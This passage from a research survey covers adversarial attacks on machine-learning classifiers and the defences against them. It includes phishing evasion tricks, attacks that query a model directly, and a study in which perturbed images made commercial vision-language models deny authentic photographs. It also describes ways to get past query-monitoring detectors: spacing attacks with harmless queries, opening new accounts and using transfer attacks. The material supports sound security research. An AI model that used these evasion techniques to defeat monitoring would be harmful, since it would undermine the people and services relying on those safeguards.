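Raff and colleagues calculate when the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then do equally well when

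z = A × p.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, so its accuracy must be at least 94.05%.

Real robust models do much worse under attack than on ordinary inputs. Given the CIFAR-10 figures above and an ordinary classifier that fails under every attack, the robust network makes fewer errors only if attacks make up more than about 7.3% of inputs and stay within the norm bound. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. They still advise most companies against robust models, partly because training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

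### How phishing pages get past a detector

Observation can show whether real attackers behave as Gilmer and colleagues expect. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then studied a security company that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate a known company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 most imitated websites, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages by eye until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The system had marked most of the others as uncertain simply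 because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The researchers counted these tricks in the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| blurring the logo | 23 |
| cropping | 20 |
| leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| leaving out the logo | 13 |
| using a different logo | 12 |
| stretching the logo | 11 |
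| overlaying or repeating forms and images | 10 |
| adding a background pattern | 8 |
| disguising the login text, for example with misspellings such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| masking part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the text in a logo, and phishers have used them for decades. All the tricks count as content-constrained inputs, since the page only has to persuade a visitor to type in a password. Cropping or stretching a logo would usually also exceed any common norm bound.

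These pages are adversarial examples in the broad sense, because the attackers apparently chose them to make a model fail. The study therefore confirms that people attack image classifiers with some success. The evidence that they do so without gradients is weaker. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain, because a blurred logo could come from guesswork or from an optimisation procedure, and only the attacker could say which. They consider guesswork more likely because it takes little effort and works.

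The study's method is also most likely to miss the most successful attacks and the subtlest ones. The sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, so if an attack had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the analysts would never have seen it. A page with an imperceptible perturbation would also have looked like any other phishing page to researchers sorting by eye.

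Phishers may also have avoided gradient methods because they could not get enough outputs from the detector. To learn how it classified a phishing page, an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a similar obstacle at Facebook, where a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, suspicious accounts and unusual activity before a classifier evaluates the content. A spammer who fails usually cannot tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

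Academic research has mostly studied settings other than those real attackers target. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used image data, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and one in five tested a real system.

### Documented incidents

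Eykholt and colleagues examine four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

In the first case, researchers found that Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, had left source code and passwords on a badly configured server. An attacker could have downloaded information about the model and prepared adversarial examples on their own computer, with no limit on queries.

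In the second, researchers noticed that the email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent the service many emails, used the scores to train a copy of the model and designed messages that evaded the original.

In the third, the antivirus company Kaspersky tested its own cloud-based malware detector. Its researchers submitted descriptions of harmless and malicious files, trained a copy on the detector's verdicts and used the copy to create malware that the detector missed.

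Only the fourth case was a crime. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to make moving faces, then fed them to a face-recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices through a shell company. The app apparently let them try as often as they liked, and Eykholt and colleagues describe the attack as closer to brute force than to a designed perturbation.

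In every case, a leak, an open service or a program on the attacker's own device gave the attacker, or could have given them, as many answers as they wanted. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that companies should protect and monitor access to their models instead of relying only on making the models robust, and they tested one form of monitoring in a simulation. But the assumptions of the standard game sometimes hold. The Clearview leak would have given an attacker white-box access, and Proofpoint and Kaspersky placed no effective limit on queries.

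Raff and colleagues re-examined eight supposedly real-world cases, including the Clearview and Proofpoint ones, and think ordinary precautions could have dealt with most of them. In their view, robust models help most when someone has already stolen a company's data, or when the company has to give its model to users who can take it apart. The antivirus program Cylance is an example of the second situation. Researchers found a list inside the program that protected harmless software from false alarms. When they copied text associated with that list into malicious files, the program accepted the files. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies there, because anyone could buy the program and study it.

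Four or eight cases are too few to show how common each kind of attack is. Most of them became public because researchers reported them, and criminals who find a working attack have good reason to keep it secret. Raff and colleagues also left out incidents in which people fooled a model without any algorithm, so their list omits the simplest attacks.

### How many queries outsiders can make

Incidents show what happened when attackers had easy access, but not how common easy access is. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked people who build AI systems about this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners from every part of the world answered their anonymous questionnaire, 70 of them only partially. About half had models in production.

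Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private. The most common arrangement (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, and the next most common (25.1%) gave them no access. A further 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the results, which mostly limits an attacker to transfer attacks.

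Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could make and compared the answers with the smallest number that published attacks had needed. Model-stealing attacks are relevant because an attacker can use the stolen copy to prepare adversarial examples.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
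|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | – | – |
| fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| more than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| unlimited | about 15.5% | – | – |

The remaining 19% gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that access tends to be either full or absent, while researchers mostly study the cases in between. They also conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker.

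The first part of this conclusion follows from the figures, but the mismatch is smaller than it looks. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a model that allows 100,000. About 24% of all respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries, which is more than half of those who allowed any. Most published evasion attacks would stay within these models' query limits. For the other respondents, a limit below 100 would stop most published methods, but not necessarily a crude one such as the random lines that fooled a digit classifier in a few queries.

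The survey covers only access that companies grant, so it leaves out leaks like the one at Clearview. Three quarters of the respondents' companies were headquartered in Europe or North America. The researchers also excluded people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the figures are weak evidence about the chatbots that now answer questions from the public.

Many papers don't clearly define the attacker they study. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction stated a threat model explicitly. Some of the stated threat models did not match the experiments.

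### When simple tricks stop working

The phishing study covers a period when blurring a logo was enough to evade detection, so it cannot show what attackers would do if blurring stopped working. Because attackers choose the easiest method that succeeds, a better detector might push them towards more elaborate ones.

Simple tricks can keep working even against a malware detector built to resist attack. In 2020, entrants in one competition submitted detectors, and entrants in a second tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector included a layer meant to catch attackers who adapted their files to its answers, and it stopped 77% of the malware submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program.

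In the second competition, in 2021, entrants had to rewrite ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Entrants could make as many queries as they liked and saw the probability that each detector assigned, but the ranking favoured those who used fewer queries. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The query counts do not reflect how much work each team did. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winning team, two scientists from Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work and made its last submission on day 42, the final day. The team with 9,982 queries appears to have automated the search and probably put in much less effort.

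The winners said they first considered training a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea because the leading team had used so few. Without the pressure to match that low count, they might have chosen the copy. So such methods may be rare among phishers because of current prices, and they could become more common if human skill became more expensive than queries or if automated attacks became easier to run.

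Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues instead, in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that many research papers concern an attacker who acts subtly and on a small scale. Berlin's argument applies less to that attacker, who gives defenders fewer examples to learn from.

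Gilmer and colleagues cite spam as a case where both sides keep adapting. When spammers began to misspell telltale words, researchers built a filter that could handle the misspellings. It was useful against the spam of the time, but years later there was still no perfect filter. A defender who moves second can train on the attacker's latest method, but in the standard game the defender moves first and needs a single model that withstands every permitted attack.

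Gilmer and colleagues propose testing whether a defence would survive if the attacker changed method by training the model on some families of changes that preserve an image's content and measuring its accuracy on others. They warn that this would still not be enough against an intelligent attacker.

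## The view that the weakness lies in the model

Gilmer and colleagues see little connection between the standard game and real security. Carlini and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still think the game measures something important. They call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited and agree that a model can withstand norm-bounded attacks and still fail against realistic ones. However, they think a model that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.

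### A necessary condition

On this view, robustness within a norm ball is necessary for security but not sufficient. A model that fails against perturbations inside the ball will also fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions, but a model that withstands them may still fail against that attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also treat robustness within the norm ball as a necessary condition. They add that researchers who cannot make progress on such a carefully defined problem have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

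The argument depends on how two sets of images are related. Let N be the altered images inside the norm ball and R the altered images that a real attacker could submit. If every image in N is also in R, any error in N is an error that the real attacker could exploit, and so

AR(N) ≤ AR(R),

where AR is the adversarial risk over each set. Someone who uploads a picture to a website can set every pixel, so R contains N. Someone who puts stickers on a street sign cannot control each pixel in a car's camera, so some of N is out of reach. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the usual assumption of direct access to a model's inputs may fail for malware and language. In such cases the inequality no longer follows, and their "almost certainly" is a judgement from experience.

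Invalid images, which no longer match their labels, only slightly lower the score needed for security. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count of such images in CIFAR-10, a classifier that read every attacked image correctly would score about 93%. Even their record network scored far lower, mostly because it misclassified images that people could still recognise.

A limit on queries is a more serious problem for the argument, because an attacker with few queries may never find the adversarial examples in the norm ball. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the other way round. A model can therefore fail the white-box test and still withstand a weaker attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treated it as an open question whether defences that white-box attacks had already broken could do so.

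Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They let a defender keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, only if it is easy to replace and queries reveal nothing about it. The random cell borders in Głuch and Urbanke's defence are easy to redraw, but every label reveals a little about where they are. By this standard they are a poor secret unless the defender redraws them often or limits queries.

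### A realistic attack inside the norm ball

A limit on queries does not stop a transfer attack, which may need no queries to the target model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on commercial models that answer questions about pictures. They altered pictures by using PGD on publicly available image encoders, mostly with the standard bound of 8/255, and then showed them to the commercial models.

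In one test, six models were asked five times each whether eight altered photographs of well-documented historical events were authentic. The share of answers that called the events fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini model. In another test, photographs of ten public figures were altered so that each person would pass for each of the others. Four models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the intended person in 22% to 54%.

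In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of an attacker who needed an indistinguishable change. Zhang and colleagues argue that such cases now exist because people trust these models to check pictures for them, and an obvious alteration would give a reader reason to doubt the answer. Their setting still matches the standard game only loosely, since the attacker chooses the starting picture and has no fixed ε. For pictures containing prominent text, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the bound to 32/255. But this attacker can make any change in the standard ball, so the necessary condition applies, and the models failed it in attacks that no query limit hindered.

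### Why the attacker's computing time should not be limited

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, object to threat models that artificially restrict an attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. They say that a defence is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example against it takes ten seconds instead of one. Cryptographers also assume limited computing power, but they design their schemes so that breaking them would take any attacker impractically long, which a tenfold slowdown does not achieve.

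Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its perturbed copy, shows how much a limit on attack steps can matter. Its developers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a bound of 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released network and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. The defence had made the loss bumpier around the images, so the attack needed more steps, but adversarial examples still existed. The developers acknowledged the result but said their own figures came from different, unreleased networks.

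Goodfellow had just used this defence to show how to choose between models. By his figures, the defence was worth the accuracy it lost on ordinary inputs if attacks made up at least 7.1% of all inputs. He based that calculation on a ten-step attack and warned that a smarter attack could change it. If the network he plotted was as weak as the released one, the defence would hardly ever be worth using.

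The argument about computing time does not apply directly to queries. A white-box attacker runs PGD on their own computer, where the defender can neither see nor stop it, but queries go through the defender's service, where the defender can count, charge for or refuse them. Głuch and Urbanke also allow unlimited computing time, so they can accept the argument about computing time and still insist on a query limit. Athalye and colleagues say only that a compelling threat model should let the attacker know the model's design and training algorithm and make queries, without specifying how many.

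### Defences that only stopped weak attacks

Athalye and colleagues distrust such limits because many defences had seemed strong only against weak attacks. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the threat models their developers had chosen.

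One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this code the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to find an attack. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 50% to 0%. It reduced the accuracy of a version combined with adversarial training from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training reached on its own.

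Another defence resized each image at random and placed it at a random position on a larger canvas. Its developers called an attack that covered many more of these random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over randomly drawn sizes and positions and lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked all ten times they tested it.

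An early warning sign of such failures can be a defence that appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, so a result like this probably means that the stronger attack is not working properly. For example, the combined version of thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% on images prepared on another network.

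Developers tested their defences better after 2018, but attacks still broke them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences and, using existing techniques, substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended or baseline model. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

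More recent work has found the same pattern in other fields. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking twelve defences for language models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defences against reconstructing a model's training data looked stronger than they were because researchers had tested them with fixed attacks.

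These counts do not show that every defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and the main claims of adversarial training held up in the 2018 tests. The counts also come mostly from experts who studied each defence closely, and many real attackers lack that skill. Tramèr and colleagues believed that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published image defences, is based on the expectation that the task was hard for the models of the time but not intractable. If such automation works, attackers will need much less expertise.

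### Which errors an attacker can use

In a subsection of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow explains why he does not share his co-authors' view that more errors on ordinary inputs make a system less secure. Ordinary machine learning is concerned with how often a model meets an input it gets wrong. In security, he argues, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models.

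The fast gradient sign method shows why the number of errors can be a misleading measure of vulnerability. It turns each starting image into exactly one altered image. Together these altered images take up no volume in the space of possible inputs, just as a line has no area, yet most undefended models misclassify nearly all of them. An attacker does not need a large region of errors if a simple procedure can find an error directly.

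Repetition can also make a rare error common. Suppose a spam filter wrongly accepts one spam message in a hundred. A spammer who tries a hundred different messages can expect about one to get through, and can then send that message a million times. The filter's error rate on this spammer's mail is now close to 100%, although the filter has not changed.

In his lecture, Goodfellow says that, given two models with the same volume of errors, he would choose the one whose mistakes are harder to find, less useful to the attacker and less likely to be shared with related models. He would also prefer a model that is less confident when it is wrong, is harder to reconstruct through queries, or answers randomly so that it does not keep repeating the same mistake. Random answers do not guarantee this, because the attack on random resizing found images that fooled the model on all ten draws.

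This position belongs partly to both sides of the dispute. Goodfellow treats findable errors as a property of the model, but his criteria are close to Głuch and Urbanke's query complexity, which measures how hard a model's errors are to find. His disagreement with his co-authors depends on how the attacker searches. An attacker who submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong benefits from every extra error, while one who follows gradients or reuses images that fooled another model cares mainly about where the errors are.

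### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Small-norm failures can also matter when nobody is attacking. If a slight change leaves the horse in a photograph plainly visible but the model no longer labels it "horse", the original label must have depended on something other than what people use to recognise a horse. Goodfellow compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Such a clue works only as long as it accompanies the right answer, so a classifier that relies on one may do well on a test set and fail when the camera or the surroundings change.

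One reason Carlini and colleagues give for testing robustness without a security motive is to compare machines with people. Some classifiers match or exceed human accuracy on ordinary images, yet an attacker can often reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing, so robustness tests measure progress that ordinary accuracy does not measure.

The other reason is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have a chance of only

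1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

of revealing it. An attacker searches for the failure directly. If even a powerful attacker cannot make the system fail, this is strong evidence that chance will not do so either.

The inference is much weaker when the attacker succeeds. Gilmer and colleagues' network on the concentric spheres had adversarial examples close to typical points, but its errors were so rare that nobody would ever see it fail in ordinary use. A successful attack also shows that the model relies on something people do not, but it doesn't show what that is. Carlini and colleagues note that people with little time to look also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples, so the comparison does not entirely favor people.

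The critics largely accept this motive. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning in general, because an error is worth removing if possible, even if an attacker found it. They object to papers that claim to improve security.

### Passing the test without solving the problem

Goodfellow had hoped that some simple idea would make models robust inside the norm ball, where researchers can measure robustness, and would also work on inputs they cannot easily label. By 2018 he called the outcome disappointing. The best methods trained models specifically for robustness inside the ball, and that robustness did not extend beyond it. Mathematical guarantees had the same limitation, because each applied only to a particular ball.

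This does not refute the necessary condition, which does not imply that robustness would carry over to other changes. It does make the condition less useful as a guide for research, because a model could meet it without learning the underlying task, as a student can pass an exam by memorising the answers. Goodfellow recommended looking for methods that improve robustness without training on the attack, since he thought these more likely to work against other attacks.

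A strict test can also undervalue imperfect but helpful defences, because the standard score does not depend on how much effort the attack took. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if attackers have little to gain from evading it, or if the features it checks are hard to change. A social network can use a weak filter if users report what it misses and the site bans repeat offenders.

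In 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* tested three combinations of weak defences and found them not much stronger than the individual defences against an adaptive attacker. A partial defence is useful if it makes each attack take more work, but not if an attacker can do the extra work once and reuse the result. Arguing that a partial defence is useful therefore requires an estimate of the attacker's work, which robust accuracy does not provide.

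### Refining the norm test in 2026

Researchers are still improving norm-based evaluation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to measuring robustness at a single bound. They propose the whole curve

ρ(ε) = share of inputs whose smallest fooling perturbation is larger than ε,

for each of the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Suppose the smallest changes that fool one model on four images are 3, 9, 9 and 9 steps out of 255, and those for another model are 2, 6, 20 and 20. At a bound of 8 the first model leads by 75% to 50%, but at a bound of 12 it trails by 0% to 50%.

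Such reversals are common in practice. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from the value RobustBench uses, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the l2 ranking. All ten ImageNet models they ranked under l-infinity moved by at least two places. A low score at 8/255 is still evidence of weakness, but the models may rank differently at another bound.

They also let the evaluator choose a computation budget, measured in forward and backward passes through the network, and select a mix of attacks to suit it. Under l1, their mix did at least as well as AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000, so the larger budget revealed weaknesses that the smaller one had missed.

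## Whether a limit on queries can be enforced

Głuch and Urbanke want to judge models against an attacker with a limited number of queries. This is realistic only if a defender can limit users to fewer queries than an attack needs. Attacks on image models now need so few queries that a cap low enough to stop them would also block ordinary customers, so defenders have to look for signs of an attack in the queries themselves.

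### From 100,000 queries to about 50

The Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's predicted labels, originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. Later label-only attacks cut this by a factor of ten to a thousand, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). In that paper's test on an ImageNet classifier, the RayS attack took a median of 328 queries to bring the median perturbation down to 8/255.

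Attackers who see scores need even fewer queries. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on all 9,498 test images that it classified correctly. They compared their attack, RIBA, with two older ones under the 8/255 bound.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
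|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

RIBA saves queries by doing more work on the attacker's own computer. A small network learns from the answers so far to predict how well a perturbation will work, and the attack uses these predictions to adjust its next attempt 120 times before sending it. Attackers can therefore replace some queries with computing time, which a defender cannot limit.

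Attackers need more queries if they cannot see the model's scores, and also if they must aim for one particular label. In targeted tests in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), HopSkipJumpAttack needed a median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet. All these counts are for altering one given picture, which is a different task from the one in Głuch and Urbanke's lower bounds.

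Even several thousand queries are cheap. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's Cloud Vision service in 2019 let each user send 1,800 queries a minute and charged $1.50 per thousand. At that price, 50 queries cost 7.5 cents and 12,625 cost about $19.

### How stateful detection works

An attacker perturbing a picture sends many nearly identical versions of it, which ordinary customers seldom do. Stateful detection, introduced by Chen and colleagues, stores past queries and raises an alarm when new ones resemble them.

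1. A neural network turns each incoming picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training makes the lists similar for a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
2. The detector measures the distance from the new list to every list saved from the same user, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the service closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would cause a false alarm if users sent them in random order.

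They ran two targeted attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the method of Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both set off one alarm every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for this detector, which needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. In 2019 that rate would have forced an attacker to open hundreds of accounts to attack one picture. But about half of RIBA's attacks on CIFAR-10 would finish before the first alarm. The defender could compare each query with fewer earlier ones, but would then need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, and attackers could evade detection more easily.

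Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector by disguising the queries. Their best attempt succeeded 76% of the time but still set off 97 alarms on average. They calculate that if the service stored each user's last 10,000 queries, avoiding every alarm would cost an attacker about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with about $20 without the detector. If the service stored queries for 100 hours instead, the attack would take more than a year.

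This detector checks each user's queries separately. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to compare every query with those of all users. This requires a much faster method of comparison, because checking one ImageNet picture directly against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on their server.

Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear. It then reads the values as one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (3,053 runs in a CIFAR-10 image). A hash function turns each run into a number that can't be predicted without a secret value. Blacklight keeps 50 of these numbers, chosen by their numerical order, as the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images share most of these numbers and unrelated images share almost none, so Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of any stored image. Searching 100,000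 fingerprints takes a few milliseconds.

Li and colleagues tested their detector, Blacklight, against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, after an average of 19 to 48 queries for the Boundary Attack and two to seven for the others. When Blacklight also rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the detector by Chen and colleagues, 78% to 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded if the attacker continued from new accounts. That detector clears its history after each alarm, and it identified fewer than 2% of the individual attack queries.

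To test Blacklight against attacks that use fewer queries, Li and colleagues removed most of the queries from recorded attacks. Depending on the attack method, Blacklight detected 89% to 100% of attacks with 50 queries left, and 31% to 100% with ten left. A thinned recording only roughly approximates an attack designed to use few queries, but the results suggest that Blacklight depends much less on long attacks than its predecessor did.

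### The simulation on CIFAR-10

Eykholt and colleagues, who argue for monitoring access to models, simulated attacks with and without a detector. They used PGD, which relies on gradients, and the Square Attack, which relies only on queries, against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one. They ran 100 trials for each combination of attack and network. They first let every attack run until it succeeded, then repeated the trials with a version of the detector Blacklight that stored the last 50 queries.

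| Network | Attack | Average queries without a detector | Attacks that Blacklight stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | PGD | 7 | 59 of 100 |
| ordinary | Square Attack | 63 | 76 of 100 |
| adversarially trained | PGD | 21 | 93 of 100 |
| adversarially trained | Square Attack | 72 | 87 of 100 |

The detector did better with the adversarially trained network because attacks on that network took longer. Robust training and query monitoring therefore work better together, though neither may be enough alone.

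The results for PGD matter little in practice, because a white-box attacker can run it privately, where the detector cannot monitor it. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that a public service is very unlikely to give out gradients. The result of 87 out of 100 better indicates what monitoring can do.

The query counts are also hard to reconcile with another of their results. In a standard test, the Square Attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 82.6% to 81.3%, so nearly all attacks failed, whereas every attack in the simulation succeeded. Repeated rounds may have pushed the perturbations past the norm bound. If so, an attacker who stayed within the bound would need more queries than the table shows.

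Eykholt and colleagues found that PGD attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded more often when they inserted harmless queries between rounds of the attack. Successes rose from 7 in 100 without gaps to 14 with gaps of seven rounds and 25 with gaps of 35, and almost every attack succeeded with longer gaps. The extra queries take time and money, and an attacker who misjudges the length of the detector's memory either sets off an alarm or makes more queries than necessary.

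A memory of 50 queries is very short. Li and colleagues would store fingerprints for a day or two, and a million fingerprints take up only about 2 gigabytes. They calculate that if Blacklight cleared its memory every 24 hours, an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish even the fastest of their five attacks.

### Many users and false alarms

An attacker with many accounts can send one query from each, so a detector has to compare queries across users. The more queries it compares, the more likely two harmless ones are to match. Eykholt and colleagues tested this by running the detector Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 recordings of spoken commands, and found no false matches.

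This is encouraging, but people who compile test collections have little reason to include the same photograph twice. Real customers upload a picture again after a failed connection, crop it and retry, or send a popular image that thousands of others have sent. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give the example of a surveillance camera, whose successive frames look almost the same. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service that receives ten million queries a day would wrongly reject 10,000 of them. Li and colleagues prefer rejecting queries to closing accounts partly because a mistaken rejection does an honest user little harm.

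Lee and colleagues try to separate attacks from harmless repetition with a second test. The frames of a surveillance video do not depend on the classifier's earlier outputs, but an attacker chooses each query based on them, which leaves a pattern in the sequence of scores. The detector first collects similar queries and then looks for that pattern. On sequences that mixed harmless and malicious queries, it detected up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. The best earlier detector in their comparison detected 97% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 42%.

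Even 6% would be a heavy burden for a service with many cameras among its customers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) regard the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as fundamental, and in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* they derive upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences. To recognise more heavily disguised queries, a defender has to treat less similar pictures as matches, so more harmless pictures match too.

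### Attackers who know about the detector

Like many earlier defences, stateful detection had strong first results before an adaptive attack succeeded against it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested four detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues, against attacks that adapt to the detector, and found all four highly vulnerable. Several modified detectors did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight, using a simpler method that probes the detector less. They report that their own detector withstands the 2023 attack, but it is not yet known how well it will withstand attacks designed for it.

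Monitoring still has some value despite these results. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot query the detector itself and learns about it mainly from whether it closes an account. They estimate that this reveals at most about 5.6 bits per account, so an attacker who needs thousands of bits about the detector needs hundreds of accounts or more. Blacklight reveals more because it rejects queries openly and immediately.

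### Attacks that leave little to detect

Someone who prepares a transfer attack on their own model, the surrogate, sends the target only the finished picture. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and describes many ways researchers have made transfer more reliable, such as preparing the picture on several surrogates at once. It also reports that some transfer attacks succeed more often when attacks are given equal running time instead of an equal number of steps, so published success rates can be too low.

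Chen and colleagues accept that their detector cannot catch transfer attacks, and suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made using other networks. They tested this combination on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 0.05, using a single surrogate trained on the same images as the target.

| Network | Error on unaltered images | One-step attack | Carlini–Wagner attack | Carlini–Wagner attack, targeted |
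|---|---|---|---|---|
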